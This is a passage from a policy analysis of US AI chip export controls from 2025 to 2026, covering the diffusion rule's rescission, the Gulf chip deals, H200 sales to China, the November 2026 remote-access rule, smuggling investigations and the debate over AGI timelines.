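BIS stopped enforcing the rule in May 2025, but its formal removal is unconfirmed. In July 2026, the Federal Register's online record for the regulation (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025) linked to an entry in the government's 2025 regulatory agenda titled "Rescinding: Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion", which shows that BIS planned to remove the rule. The record didn't link to a published notice removing it, though such a notice could exist without appearing there.

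If the rule's text is still in the regulations, a later administration might revive parts of it by changing enforcement policy, though the allocations run only to 2027. If BIS has removed the text, that administration would have to write a new rule.

Officials had considered replacements before the announcement. Reuters reported in late April 2025 that they might abandon the three groups in favor of agreements with individual governments, and might lower the limit for license-free orders from about 1,700 H100s to 500, which would have been stricter than Biden's rule. In July, Bloomberg reported a draft that would restrict shipments to Malaysia and Thailand, which officials suspected were smuggling routes.

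The closest thing to a successor was the export program, which another part of the Commerce Department runs. CNAS, commenting on the AI Action Plan that July, contrasted the plan's promotion of American AI with the diffusion rule and the backlash it had caused among allies. According to Baker Botts' *U.S. Launches American AI Exports Program*, the department launched the program on October 21, at the end of a 90-day deadline. The department took applications from April 1 to June 30, 2026, and meant to decide on each within 60 days of finding it complete (Federal Register, 2026). It named the first consortia in mid-November, about two months after the schedule implied it would decide on the last applications.

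The program promotes sales and doesn't limit how many chips a country may buy, so it replaces only the lock-in half of the diffusion rule. BIS addressed the other half through a series of measures, most recently the country licenses of November 2026, but none of them restored a worldwide system of caps.

### The agreements with the Gulf states

President Trump arrived in Saudi Arabia the day BIS announced the rescission and went on to the United Arab Emirates two days later. The chip agreements from that trip show how bargaining with individual governments differed from applying a general rule.

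The US and UAE governments announced an AI campus in Abu Dhabi that would eventually draw five gigawatts of power. Reuters reported a preliminary agreement to let the UAE import 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year. A fifth would go to G42, an Emirati AI company, and the rest to American companies building there. The UAE promised to invest in American data centers at least as large as its own. In Saudi Arabia, Nvidia agreed to supply Humain, a new state-owned AI company, beginning with 18,000 chips.

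The diffusion rule would have blocked much of the Emirati plan. To place 400,000 chips a year in the UAE and stay under the 7 percent limit, the American companies would have needed a combined total of about 5.7 million chips of that class by the end of the first year. Epoch AI expected Nvidia to make 5.9 million in 2026.

The approvals for the Gulf's own companies were much smaller. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorized G42 and Humain to each buy up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips if they met strict security and reporting requirements. A GB300 does roughly two and a half to four times as much arithmetic as an H100, depending on how the numbers are stored, so each company could buy the equivalent of about 90,000 to 140,000 H100s. This exceeded the diffusion rule's default cap for a whole country, but the rule would have allowed an approved national operator the equivalent of 270,000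 H100s by the end of 2026.

The Trump administration therefore continued to offer chips in exchange for security measures, as the diffusion rule had proposed, but it set the terms privately for each buyer and also asked for investment in the United States. Countries with less money to invest than the UAE had less to offer, whereas the diffusion rule had given every middle-group country the same published terms. Separate deals made it easier for the United States to reward useful partners, but harder for anyone outside the government to judge whether the security conditions were adequate.

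### Whether officials rejected the AGI forecast

Neither Kessler in his statement nor BIS in its reasons for the rescission mentioned when AGI might arrive. Officials could drop the diffusion rule without rejecting a short timeline, because its preamble hadn't relied on one. Critics attacked the rule mainly for the harm it would do to allies and companies, and the administration gave similar reasons for rescinding it.

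The controls they kept are also an unreliable guide to their beliefs. The guidance on Huawei and on training Chinese models would make sense both to someone who expected AGI in 2027 and to someone worried only about ordinary military uses of AI. The Gulf agreements are similarly ambiguous. A person who expected AGI soon might accept a huge data center in Abu Dhabi if American companies ran most of it, but object strongly if the Emirati government could take control of the chips.

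The pace of the replacement is better evidence of how soon officials expected AGI. If they had believed that the decisive period would be 2026 and 2027, they would have had a strong reason to decide quickly who could buy AI chips and on what terms. Instead they promised a new rule without a date, and 18 months later they were still adding license requirements a few countries at a time. Staff shortages and disagreements within the administration could account for some of the delay. Even so, officials seem to have acted more like people competing for a market than people preparing for AGI within two years.

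## The argument that controls can loosen because AGI is not near

The lock-in argument for selling chips to China does not depend on when AGI arrives, but another argument assumes that AGI is not near. It holds that if no great leap in AI is coming soon, having good chips now gives China no decisive advantage, and export controls make the United States give up a large market for little in return.

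Brookings' *If superintelligence isn’t imminent, the Trump administration may be right* (2026) makes this case most directly. The commentary came out on February 26, about two months after President Trump agreed to let China buy Nvidia's H200, and its argument has three steps:

1. Strict controls made sense only if superintelligence was close and nobody could reach it without the best American chips. A delay of a few years would then have given American firms a permanent advantage.
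2. Progress toward superintelligence has flattened.
3. Without that prize, the controls mostly shut American suppliers out of the top of the world's biggest chip market and let Chinese chips take their place.

Brookings took the framing from an opponent, Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, who had called the H200 decision "nuts". In a January article in Foreign Affairs, Sullivan and Tal Feldman asked whether AI would accelerate toward superintelligence or plateau for a long time, and wanted much tighter controls if it accelerated. Brookings answered that AI had reached a plateau. But AI could also improve quickly at a steady rate, which is roughly what Epoch AI's index had shown since September 2024.

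Brookings's evidence for the plateau was that benchmark gains were modest, leading models had become hard to tell apart, and the promising work was in applications such as Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. Claude Code is an odd example, because a tool that writes software also speeds up AI research, and by August Claude was leading about a quarter of Anthropic's AI research.

Brookings also said that GLM-5, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu (also called Z.ai), matched such coding abilities using only Chinese chips. Zhipu later delayed GLM-5's successor after the crackdown on remote access and distillation, which suggests that the company may have been less self-sufficient than this implied.

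### GPT-5 and the end of "rapid take-off"

Talk of a plateau had spread in August 2025, when OpenAI released GPT-5 and many users found it disappointing. Newport's *What if AI Doesn't Get Much Better Than This?* quoted the AI critic Gary Marcus, who called the model "overdue, overhyped, and underwhelming". Newport attributed the large improvements in GPT-3 and GPT-4 to pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from an enormous amount of text. If pretraining was ceasing to produce such gains, AI might not get much better for a while. Obsolete's *No, AI Progress is Not Grinding to a Halt* replied that people were judging progress by a botched launch.

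In a post that Marginal Revolution's *David Sacks is correct* (2025) reprints in full, David Sacks wrote that AI progress was strong but had not matched forecasts of a "rapid take-off", in which the leading model would improve itself and leave the others behind. Instead, he wrote, the leading models had similar scores, companies kept overtaking one another, and each model was developing its own strengths. He added that this could change.

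Sacks's description of close competition still fit in November 2026, when OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied Claude Fable 5.2 on Epoch AI's index about a week after Fable had set the record. The description is weaker as a refutation of the forecasts, because the dates they gave hadn't arrived. *AI 2027*, for example, puts its takeoff in 2027. Sacks was also describing five American companies with plenty of chips, which doesn't show whether a Chinese company with far fewer chips could keep up, and his post didn't discuss export controls.

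### Huang on AI that builds AI

Jensen Huang, who resigned as Nvidia's chief executive on November 12, 2026 (Mills, 2026, *Jensen Huang, an architect of the AI boom, resigns as Nvidia CEO*), doesn't say that AGI is far off. When an interviewer at a conference that September asked him whether AI had reached human-level intelligence, he said it had (杨, 2026, *黄仁勋再谈AI危险论*). But he rejects the idea that AGI, or AI that builds AI, changes everything at once.

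Huang describes recursive self-improvement in technical terms, as reported by 龙 (2026) in *黄仁勋发声：“AI末日论”是“不讲科学的哗众取宠”*. In his account, a model practices on problems, reflects on its mistakes and produces new training data. Engineers add what it has learned through a small set of extra weights, without changing the main model, and later retrain the main model on the accumulated experience. Huang called these reasonable engineering ideas and said some people were using the term "recursive self-improvement" to suggest a technology spiraling out of control. He argued that a company still has to test a product before releasing it, whatever it does internally.

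Familiar methods could produce either a runaway process or one that fades, so this list of methods doesn't settle whether the process compounds. Testing before release doesn't settle it either, since a company whose models speed up its research gains the advantage before it releases anything.

Huang also listed failed predictions, and some of his examples are good. Radiologists are in greater demand than ever, although someone predicted that AI would replace them within five years. He also cited a 2025 prediction that AI would write 90 percent of code within 6 to 12 months. That was wrong for the industry, but it came true late for at least one company, Anthropic, which reported in an October 2026 securities filing that Claude had written over 90 percent of its code contributions in September, according to Infobae (2026).

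Some people who don't sell chips also doubt that AGI is imminent. The AI Now Institute, which studies the power of technology companies, argues that the promise of imminent AGI skews many policy debates. This is a fair reason to ask for evidence, and a good deal of evidence was available by late 2026.

### What happened to the plateau

Some of the contrary evidence predates the Brookings commentary. Epoch AI reported in *Data Insights* on December 23, 2025, that AI progress had sped up. The best score on its index had risen by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterward. Epoch AI noted a similar pattern in METR's measure of the length of tasks AI can complete, which began rising 40 percent faster in October 2024. The earliest scores are very uncertain, so the size of the speed-up is too, but a plateau would require the later rate to be close to zero.

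Until March 5, 2026, a week after the commentary appeared, no American model had scored more than about 158 on the index. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 on its release on November 9. That is a gain of about 16 points in eight months, compared with between nine and ten at the trend rate of 14 points a year.

A newer test, ARC-AGI-3, shows a larger change. It puts a model in small interactive games without instructions, so the model must work out the rules and the goal by trial and error. When *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) introduced the test in March, people could solve every game and the leading models scored under 1 percent. *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79 percent in November. *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes ARC Prize results in which GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3 percent on the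 standard setup and 100 percent on one adapted for OpenAI's models. The adapted setup makes the perfect score less comparable, but the standard scores are enough to rule out a plateau.

The objection that developers train for the test has little force against results on open mathematical problems, which have no answers to memorize. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026), a LessWrong post from December, counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems as resolved in the previous six months, during a wave of AI results. That was more than between 1992 and 2025 combined, and the earlier record for a single year was four. In November, AI also helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about the prime numbers. Only about a fifth of AI's results among the top 300 problems were counterexamples, so most of this work was more than a search for a case that breaks a rule.

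The claim that AI progress had plateaued was wrong. Pretraining alone could still be bringing smaller gains than before, since Epoch AI links the faster progress to models that reason in steps and to reinforcement learning, in which a model practices and is rewarded for success. But even that would do little to support selling chips, because long reasoning and repeated practice also take a great deal of compute.

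### Full self-improvement is a separate question

Someone can accept all this and still doubt that AI will soon build its successors without people. A computer can often check whether a mathematical proof is right, but research also involves choosing which questions to ask and noticing which results matter, and models are worse at that. For *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), Epoch AI gave six recent models tasks from its own work in November. None met the standard it expects of its employees on any task. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on first attempts and had trouble picking out the key findings. *The Epoch Brief* (Epoch AI, 2026) describes an earlier test, based on a complex board game, which suggested that AI struggles to learn from experience.

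These weaknesses are in the skills an automated researcher would need most. They could disappear as quickly as the low scores on ARC-AGI-3 did, or hold back full self-improvement for years.

Rhodium Group separates the date of full self-improvement from its effects, which might arrive gradually or give the leader a decisive advantage. Huang could therefore be right that the effects will be gradual even if Amodei is right that they will begin soon. The results of 2026 refute Brookings's claim about a plateau but not Huang's claim about gradual effects.

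### Reasons for controls that don't depend on AGI

Even if Brookings had been right and progress had stopped in February 2026, that would justify resuming sales only if the controls' sole purpose were to win a race to superintelligence. The official reasons for the 2022 rule and the diffusion rule, such as nuclear weapons, cyberattacks and surveillance, don't depend on AGI, and the first step of the Brookings argument leaves them out.

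Cyberattack is now the strongest of these reasons. After Anthropic gave selected partners Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, Epoch AI found a spike in reported software flaws. That month the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued to Huang that more compute gives American companies time to repair their software first, and that a thousand automated hackers are less dangerous than a million. Both points hold even if models get no smarter than they are now.

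Huang replied that China's compute had already passed the threshold for such a model, because Mythos had needed only a "fairly mundane" amount. He said China could make up for weaker chips by using more of them, since it has plenty of electricity. Patel answered that there was no threshold, because any additional compute helps. If Huang is right, extra American chips add little to the danger, whereas Patel's view implies that every shipment adds to it. Patel seems right about using such a model, even if Huang is right about training one, because the number of copies a country can run depends on how many chips it has.

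The military reason is harder to apply to ordinary chip sales. In May 2026 Huang said that China had "more than ample" technology for its national security needs, according to Fox Business' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang warns China has ‘all the chips they need’*. He had an interest in saying so, but a government that controls the country's data centers can give its armed forces priority access to them. Controls probably can't keep the Chinese military from running good models, though they can make it compete with Chinese companies for chips. Controls may not prevent surveillance either, since it mostly involves running trained models on huge numbers of images and messages, and older chips may be good enough for that.

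Some politicians also want to protect America's economic position. Wilkins (2026), in *Wait, Why Exactly Is It So Bad to Sell AI Chips*, considers this the real motive behind vague talk of national security, and quotes Senator Chuck Schumer calling controls the "best tool we have to outcompete China". This reason doesn't depend on AGI either, but Brookings' point about lost sales applies most strongly to it, because if the aim is economic advantage, the revenue that American chipmakers give up counts directly against the controls.

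Mowshowitz responds to this in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang*. He argues that even if AI stays an ordinary technology, chips sold to China come at the expense of American customers while chips are scarce. But the same is true of chips sold to Japan or Poland, so his argument doesn't justify singling out China without a security reason.

### If what matters is using AI widely

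Sebastian Mallaby of the Council on Foreign Relations rejects the race to AGI on other grounds. In *The AI Trilemma + Open-Weight Proliferation + the “Singularity Delusion”*, a June 2026 conversation, he argued that a brilliant model on a laboratory's server doesn't win anything by itself, because companies and armies need time to settle who is liable for its mistakes, whose data it may use and how to supervise it. Huang made a related point in September, when he compared AI to the industrial revolution. According to 林 (2026), in *黄仁勋播客现场突然接到特朗普电话，怒斥AI末日论纯属瞎编*, he said that many of the key discoveries came from Europe, but the United States won by putting them to use.

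If AGI is not near, the argument for denying China chips loses its deadline, but chips still matter. Mallaby notes that a country needs data centers and power to deploy AI across its economy. So if the decisive contest is over deploying AI, as Huang and Mallaby believe, selling China chips helps it compete. Mallaby says he doesn't share Nvidia's argument for loosening the controls, but he is open to easing them in exchange for Chinese cooperation against the spread of dangerous models.

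A long timeline to AGI weakens the case for controls on finished chips. But it gives an American official a reason to weigh the costs of those controls against the cyber and military risks, which Brookings didn't do.

### Why fast progress doesn't prove that denial works

AI improved quickly in 2026, mostly in American laboratories. That refutes the plateau claim, but it doesn't prove supporters of the controls right, because it doesn't show how much a shortage of chips holds Chinese laboratories back. In July, during the same period of rapid improvement, the Chinese model Kimi K3 came within about four months of the American frontier.

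Brookings also doubted that the controls worked, because DeepSeek and Alibaba had built very capable models in spite of them. This objection doesn't depend on the plateau. It would matter even more if AGI were close, since controls that failed during the decisive years would cost American companies sales without giving the United States a lead. Neither the small gap between Chinese and American models nor the quality of American models can settle whether the controls work.

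Fast progress also leaves less time for a new control to take effect. In both of its scenarios for 2030, Rhodium Group treats closing the routes for smuggled and rented chips as a prerequisite for any coherent policy, whether Washington wants to sell chips to China or deny it access. An official who concludes from the results of 2026 that AGI is near would still have to show that the government can close those routes in time.

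## Sales and rental of American chips to China, 2025 to 2026

Between April 2025 and November 2026, the Trump administration stopped sales of one Nvidia chip to China, allowed them again, approved a much more powerful chip, and then restricted rental of chips that Chinese companies still couldn't buy. Critics of the sales often cited how soon AGI might arrive, but the officials who made the decisions gave other reasons in public.

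### The H20 ban and its reversal

In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it needed a license to sell the H20 in China, because the chip might end up in a Chinese supercomputer. That worry dates from the first controls and does not depend on a forecast about AGI. Nvidia put the cost of the requirement at $5.5 billion. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF, 2025) objected that the American market alone is too small to pay for developing each new generation of chips.

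The administration reversed itself in July, after what Becher calls intense lobbying by Jensen Huang. As recently as March, according to Phenomenal World (2025), no major technology company had dared to suggest giving China access to leading American AI hardware. Security experts and former officials of the first Trump administration wrote to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick that the reversal "endangers the United States' economic and military edge in artificial intelligence". Such an edge could matter under both short and long AGI timelines.

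In August BIS approved the sales in return for 15 percent of the proceeds. That month David Sacks wrote a post denying a "rapid take-off." It is probably the closest thing to a timeline argument from inside the administration, though it wasn't about chip exports.

### The H200 approval

According to JD Supra, President Trump announced on December 8, 2025 that Nvidia could sell China the H200, and AMD its MI325X, if the government received 25 percent. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) turned this into a regulation on January 15, 2026, with its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips under two limits. PolicyRisk's *Nvidia Chips Get Green Light for China with Strings Attached* gives the limits as a total processing performance of 21,000 and a memory bandwidth of 6,500 gigabytes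 a second. The MI325X has a total processing performance of about 20,900, so BIS seems to have set the first limit just above it.

A seller also has to show that the sale won't leave American customers short of chips. The Chinese buyer must screen its own customers, and an independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips. The testing requirement may also have solved a legal problem, because the Constitution forbids taxes on exports. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, so the chips have to enter the United States for testing, and the government collects its 25 percent as an import tariff.

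Asianet Newsable's *US Updates License Review For Advanced Computing* (2026) describes the volume limit as half of what the manufacturer makes for the United States. The limit rises with American demand, unlike the diffusion rule's fixed national caps. For chips of this class, it would let the American advantage in new supply fall as low as two to one. The overall advantage would stay larger because American companies also buy better chips.

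Trump said that allowing H200 sales to China would support jobs, manufacturing and taxpayers, according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, said that "export controls should evolve with changes in technology" and that the sales would strengthen the American technology ecosystem. The forecasts of when advanced AI would arrive came from opponents of the sales, such as Tarun Chhabra, who testified to the Senate six days before the announcement.

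### What "a generation behind" means

Defenders of the sale stressed that the H200 was not Nvidia's best chip. It has the same processor as the H100, with more and faster memory. That processor belongs to the Hopper family, which Nvidia introduced in 2022 and had since followed with Blackwell. In December 2025 the H200 was therefore one generation behind, or about two years by the age of its design. The diffusion rule used "generation" differently, to mean about 12 months of progress in AI models.

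The table uses the manufacturers' specifications, rounded. The performance score is BIS's total processing performance. The last two columns show how many chips it would take to match a cluster of 100,000 H200s.

| Chip | Performance score | Memory (gigabytes) | Memory speed (terabytes a second) | Number needed, by score | Number needed, by memory speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 2,400 | 96 | 4.0 | 670,000 | 120,000 |
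| Nvidia H200 | 15,800 | 141 | 4.8 | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Nvidia B200 (Blackwell) | 36,000 | 192 | 8.0 | 44,000 | 60,000 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 12,500 | 128 | 3.2 | 127,000 | 150,000 |
| Huawei Ascend 950PR | 8,000 | 128 | 1.6 | 198,000 | 300,000 |

Training depends mostly on the performance score, while generating answers depends heavily on memory speed. A company would need nearly seven H20s to replace one H200 in training, but little more than one to generate answers at the same rate. Sacks's description of the H20 as "deprecated" was therefore fair for training but poor for running models.

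Huawei has two entries because its newest chip, the 950PR, handles short number formats that the 910C lacks, but the 910C has a higher score and faster memory. These counts also make Huawei look stronger than it is, since they leave out its weaker software and the difficulty of making so many chips work together. David Feith, writing for the Hudson Institute, says Nvidia's leading chips are five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's best and that the ratio could reach 17 by 2027. The B200 is only three to four and a half times as powerful on the scores above. Feith's range fits the later Blackwell Ultra, which scores about 60,000 when it works with very short numbers.

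The H200 scores less than half as high as the B200. A buyer can make up the difference with 2.3 times as many chips, more electricity and more networking. China has the electricity, and *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) rates it ahead of the G7 countries and their partners in energy. World AI computing capacity grows by a factor of 2.3 in about eight months. Being one generation behind is therefore a modest handicap for a buyer who can get unlimited numbers of chips, and the volume limit restrains China more than the age of the chip does.

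### "Selling nuclear weapons to North Korea"

Five days after the H200 rule took effect, Dario Amodei told an interviewer in Davos that shipping the chips was "a bit like selling nuclear weapons to North Korea", according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is ‘Crazy’* (2026). He conceded that the H200 wasn't Nvidia's latest chip, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says allowing Nvidia H200 sales to China is like*, but said it was better than anything China could otherwise get, which the table supports.

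He based the comparison on what the chips might soon run. *Anthropic's CEO stuns Davos with Nvidia criticism* quotes him asking the audience to imagine "100 million people smarter than any Nobel Prize winner" in a data center under one country's control. The comparison therefore depends on his timeline. An H200 isn't much like a warhead if it just writes code and answers questions for the next fifteen years, but if such chips could be running that population of geniuses by 2028, the two are at least comparable in power.

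In April, Huang called the comparison to atomic bombs "lunacy" and "a lousy analogy", NDTV reported. In May, he said in remarks carried by Tom's Hardware that a billion people have Nvidia's processors and that he recommends them to his family, whereas "I don't advocate atomic bombs to anybody". His argument holds for how people use the processors now, but it doesn't address what Amodei expects them to run later.

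Huang's reply does not address a weakness in the comparison between chips and nuclear bombs. A single bomb changes what a country can threaten, but even a thousand chips change very little, because their effect depends on how many China has in total, including those it makes, rents and already owns. Uranium would have been a closer match, because it also has a civilian use, as fuel for power stations, and its danger depends on how much a country has and how highly enriched it is.

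### Chips that Beijing didn't want

Washington approved H200 sales to ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, but few of the chips reached them. According to a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), about 600,000 H200s were held up in Hong Kong in November because Beijing had withheld approval for large imports. Several big internet companies had received about 10,000 each.

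An H200 does arithmetic as fast as an H100, so the chips in Hong Kong amounted to about two-thirds of the computing power that Epoch AI expected Huawei to produce in 2026. They would have filled Huawei's Horinger data center about seven times. Beijing left them there while its own companies were short of compute. A government that expected AGI in 2027 and thought chips would decide who got it would be unlikely to do that. Beijing may expect AGI later, or may fear dependence on American supplies more than a delay.

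On November 17, 2026, Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said that the company was no longer shipping these chips to China, where it had sold $2.4 billion worth in the quarter that ended on October 25. She didn't say why it had stopped or for how long, and nobody at Nvidia mentioned AGI as a reason. The obstacles in China would be enough to explain the decision, but Nvidia was also in political trouble at home. Huang had resigned on November 12 after the disclosure of his affair with a former executive of a customer under investigation, and he returned on November 23. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026) quotes Nvidia's new chair, Harvey Jones, as saying that "national security dynamics are making major changes in our marketplace".

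### The rule of November 19, 2026

Until that month, a Chinese company could legally rent most of the chips it couldn't buy. BIS had decided in 2009, and confirmed in 2014, that providing computing power over a network was not an export, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. If a data center in Malaysia bought chips from an American company and sold computing time on them to customers in Beijing, only the chip sale was an export.

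The new regulation from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), controls remote access by requiring licenses for the hardware. Anyone who supplies advanced chips to a data center needs a license if they know that the data center will provide a significant volume of computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country. A data center that takes on such customers later also needs a license. BIS will review applications case by case.

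"Significant" means a total performance score above 12 million, in one data center or in several that operate as one, according to Morrison Foerster. That is about 760 H200s or 330 B200s, which is enough for ordinary business computing but of little use for training a leading model. At the efficiency assumed earlier for the diffusion rule, 760 H200s would take more than ten years to perform 10<sup>26</sup> operations, the threshold at which BIS once proposed to control models.

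BIS exempted commercial recommender systems, the software that picks the next video or product to show someone. Data centers that already served Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a license.

The rule also requires licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion. Companies with American headquarters are exempt if the exporter reports the shipments, so American cloud companies keep an advantage over local ones in those five countries, much as they would have under the diffusion rule. In the same document, BIS formally removed most of the diffusion rule.

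The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) cited weapons development, cyber-espionage, theft of algorithms and disinformation as reasons for the limits. An executive order had labeled the technology "super intelligence", but the stated reasons include no forecast of when superintelligence might exist. BIS announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule. The rule appeared days before Trump left to meet Xi Jinping in Shenzhen, and Rhodium Group considers it the biggest technology control of his second term.

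A limit on renting is nonetheless the control best suited to a short timeline. It can take away chips that a company is already using, even in the middle of a training run, whereas a limit on sales only stops the company from getting more. Suppliers and banks reacted before the 90 days were up. According to *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), Dell and Supermicro reportedly told customers in Southeast Asia that they couldn't ship servers already on order, and banks put loans for some data centers on hold.

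### How many restricted chips reached China

Nanos and his co-authors at SemiAnalysis, a research firm that sells data on the chip industry, estimate that the restricted Nvidia chips that have ended up in China total more than 1.5 gigawatts. If each chip draws about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, that is roughly a million H100s, more than Huawei's expected output for 2026.

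Their public evidence comes from trade statistics. China records importing 75 times as much in servers from Taiwan, by value, as Taiwan records exporting to China. Most of that gap could have an innocent explanation, because China counts goods by where they were made and Taiwan counts them by where they went first, and the category includes ordinary servers that anyone may sell. The prices are stronger evidence, because some of the shipments averaged $350,000 to $450,000 per server, which is what a server with AI chips costs.

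The paper finds at least $11 billion of suspicious trade in public figures for 2026. At $400,000 for an eight-chip server, that would be 27,500 servers, or 220,000 chips. This is only about a fifth of the total estimate, and the rest depends on earlier years and on private sources that outsiders can't check. Even 220,000 chips would be far more than the number of H200s that Beijing appears to have let in legally.

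### Megaspeed and the December hearings

Megaspeed is a Singapore company that bought billions of dollars' worth of AI chips and rented out computing power. Investigators are examining whether it was really a Chinese company and whether it passed chips on to China. Neither allegation has been proved. Chris McGuire, who supports the chip controls he once worked on, gives the grounds for suspicion in *After Jensen Huang’s Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations. When Megaspeed became a certified Nvidia cloud provider in November 2023, it had no customers and no experience of running data centers. It ended that year with $5.7 million in cash. Alibaba then became its main customer, and lenders provided billions of dollars.

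Nvidia reportedly put Megaspeed on an internal "do not sell" list in June 2025, but Megaspeed kept receiving chips from other Nvidia customers. Rhodium Group cites reports that the Commerce Department paused its own investigation after Nvidia's general counsel contacted BIS. On November 23, 2026, the department added Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian entities to the Entity List.

House members questioned Huang in private for more than 11 hours on December 1. The 253-page record contains 138 answers of "I do not recall", according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia scrutiny shifts US debate toward tighter chip controls* (2026). Two days later he told the Senate Banking Committee that "computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman and Feldman, *Jensen Huang hearing*, 2026). He said the diversion happened further down the supply chain, among companies that aren't Nvidia's customers.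 He also testified that Nvidia had developed software to help detect smuggling. A Justice Department official told Newsweek that the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or Nvidia.

Huang defended the sale of older chips where the government permits it, and Senator Katie Britt called that position "totally unacceptable". The committee authorized a subpoena for Lutnick in case he doesn't appear voluntarily on December 17.

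McGuire's main complaint is that nobody learned how many chips went to Megaspeed or where they are now. Without that number, estimates of China's compute could be off by hundreds of thousands of chips, and judgments about how well the controls have worked could also be wrong.

### The bills before Congress

No new chip law had passed by December 5, 2026, but McGuire expected Congress to pass three measures by the end of the year. The AI Overwatch Act would write the ban on selling Blackwell chips to China into law for at least 18 months, so that a president couldn't trade it away. If it took effect in January 2027, the 18 months would end in mid-2028, in the middle of the years Amodei considers critical.

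The MATCH Act, which concerns chipmaking equipment, would ban exports to China of all ASML's immersion lithography machines, the best that Chinese factories can still buy. Secretary of State Marco Rubio told senators in June that equipment controls were crucial to a lead that is "not irreversible", according to ABC News. But Erich Grunewald's estimate of the delay implies that a new equipment control wouldn't affect Chinese models until about the end of 2031. The act therefore makes most sense to people who think AGI could take that long.

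Nanos and colleagues also expect action on the Remote Access Security Act. The act would extend the export control law to remote access itself, whereas the November rule covers rentals only through the supply of chips. Morrison Foerster calls some of BIS's claims about the legality of earlier rentals contestable, and a statute would leave less room for legal dispute.

### Rhodium Group's two policies, by year

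Rhodium Group's December scenarios compare the compute installed in the United States with all the compute available to Chinese firms, under either strict controls or a "transactional" policy of rental through American cloud companies. For each policy, Rhodium assumes slow expansion of Chinese chip production in one scenario and fast expansion in another, so the scenarios don't estimate whether the policy itself causes the expansion.

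The table converts these gaps into rough delays using Amodei's estimate that training costs fall by a factor of four each year. At that rate, a sevenfold gap equals a delay of about 17 months.

| Policy and Chinese chip production | Gap in 2027 | Delay in 2027 | Gap in 2030 | Delay in 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transactional, slow expansion | 7x | 17 months | 5x | 14 months |
| Transactional, fast expansion | 7x | 17 months | 3x | 10 months |
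| Strict, slow expansion | 12x | 22 months | 17x | 25 months |
| Strict, fast expansion | 12x | 22 months | 5x | 14 months |

If AGI arrives in 2027, strict enforcement gains about five months more than the transactional policy. This figure may be too high, because the difference is only two months under the Institute for Progress's estimate of eight months for a tenfold gap.

If AGI arrives in 2030 and Chinese chip factories expand slowly under either policy, strict enforcement gains 11 months. It gains four or five months if the factories expand fast under either policy, and nothing if the controls themselves cause the fast expansion, as Huang predicts.

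Rhodium's figures end in 2030, but the trends matter to anyone with a longer timeline. Between 2027 and 2030, the gap falls from 12x to 5x in the strict case with fast expansion, and from 7x to 5x in the transactional case with slow expansion. If both kept falling at the same rates for three more years, the gap in 2033 would be about 2x under strict enforcement and 3.6x under the transactional policy. Someone who expects AGI in 2033 and agrees with Huang that controls speed up the growth of Chinese chipmaking should prefer to keep selling, but anyone who thinks Beijing will build up its factories regardless should prefer strict enforcement in every year.

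Rhodium estimates that the 2027 gap would be 6x without either policy, which is smaller than in the transactional scenario. Letting Chinese companies rent openly while closing the other routes would leave them with less compute than they have under a ban they can evade. But closing those routes requires enforcement, and Emily Kilcrease of the Center for a New American Security says the Commerce Department has lost technical expertise. Rhodium thinks the most likely outcome is an inconsistent mix of the two policies, because the White House fears Chinese retaliation and its technology advisers keep gaining and losing influence.

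## China's aims, safety cooperation and slower AI development

Beijing kept out most of the approved H200s while its own AI companies were short of chips, which doesn't fit the usual picture of two countries racing to AGI. American chips speed up the Chinese government's progress if it is racing, but if it isn't, denying it chips might start the race that supporters of the controls want to win.

### The government's plans and the laboratories' ambitions

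The Chinese government's published plans are mostly about using AI. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* describes the national AI plan of 2017 and the newer "AI Plus" initiative as programs for bringing AI into manufacturing, health care, drug discovery, research, education and government services. In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, set AI Plus targets for AI agents, smart devices and similar products to pass 70 percent adoption by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030. Models a year behind the American ones would probably be good enough to meet both targets. The 2017 plan also called for China to become the world's main center of AI innovation by 2030, so the government cares about the frontier, though that goal isn't a plan to build AGI.

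State spending suggests similar priorities. The $47 billion chip fund of May 2024 supports an industry that takes many years to build, so it seems poorly suited to preparing for AGI in 2027.

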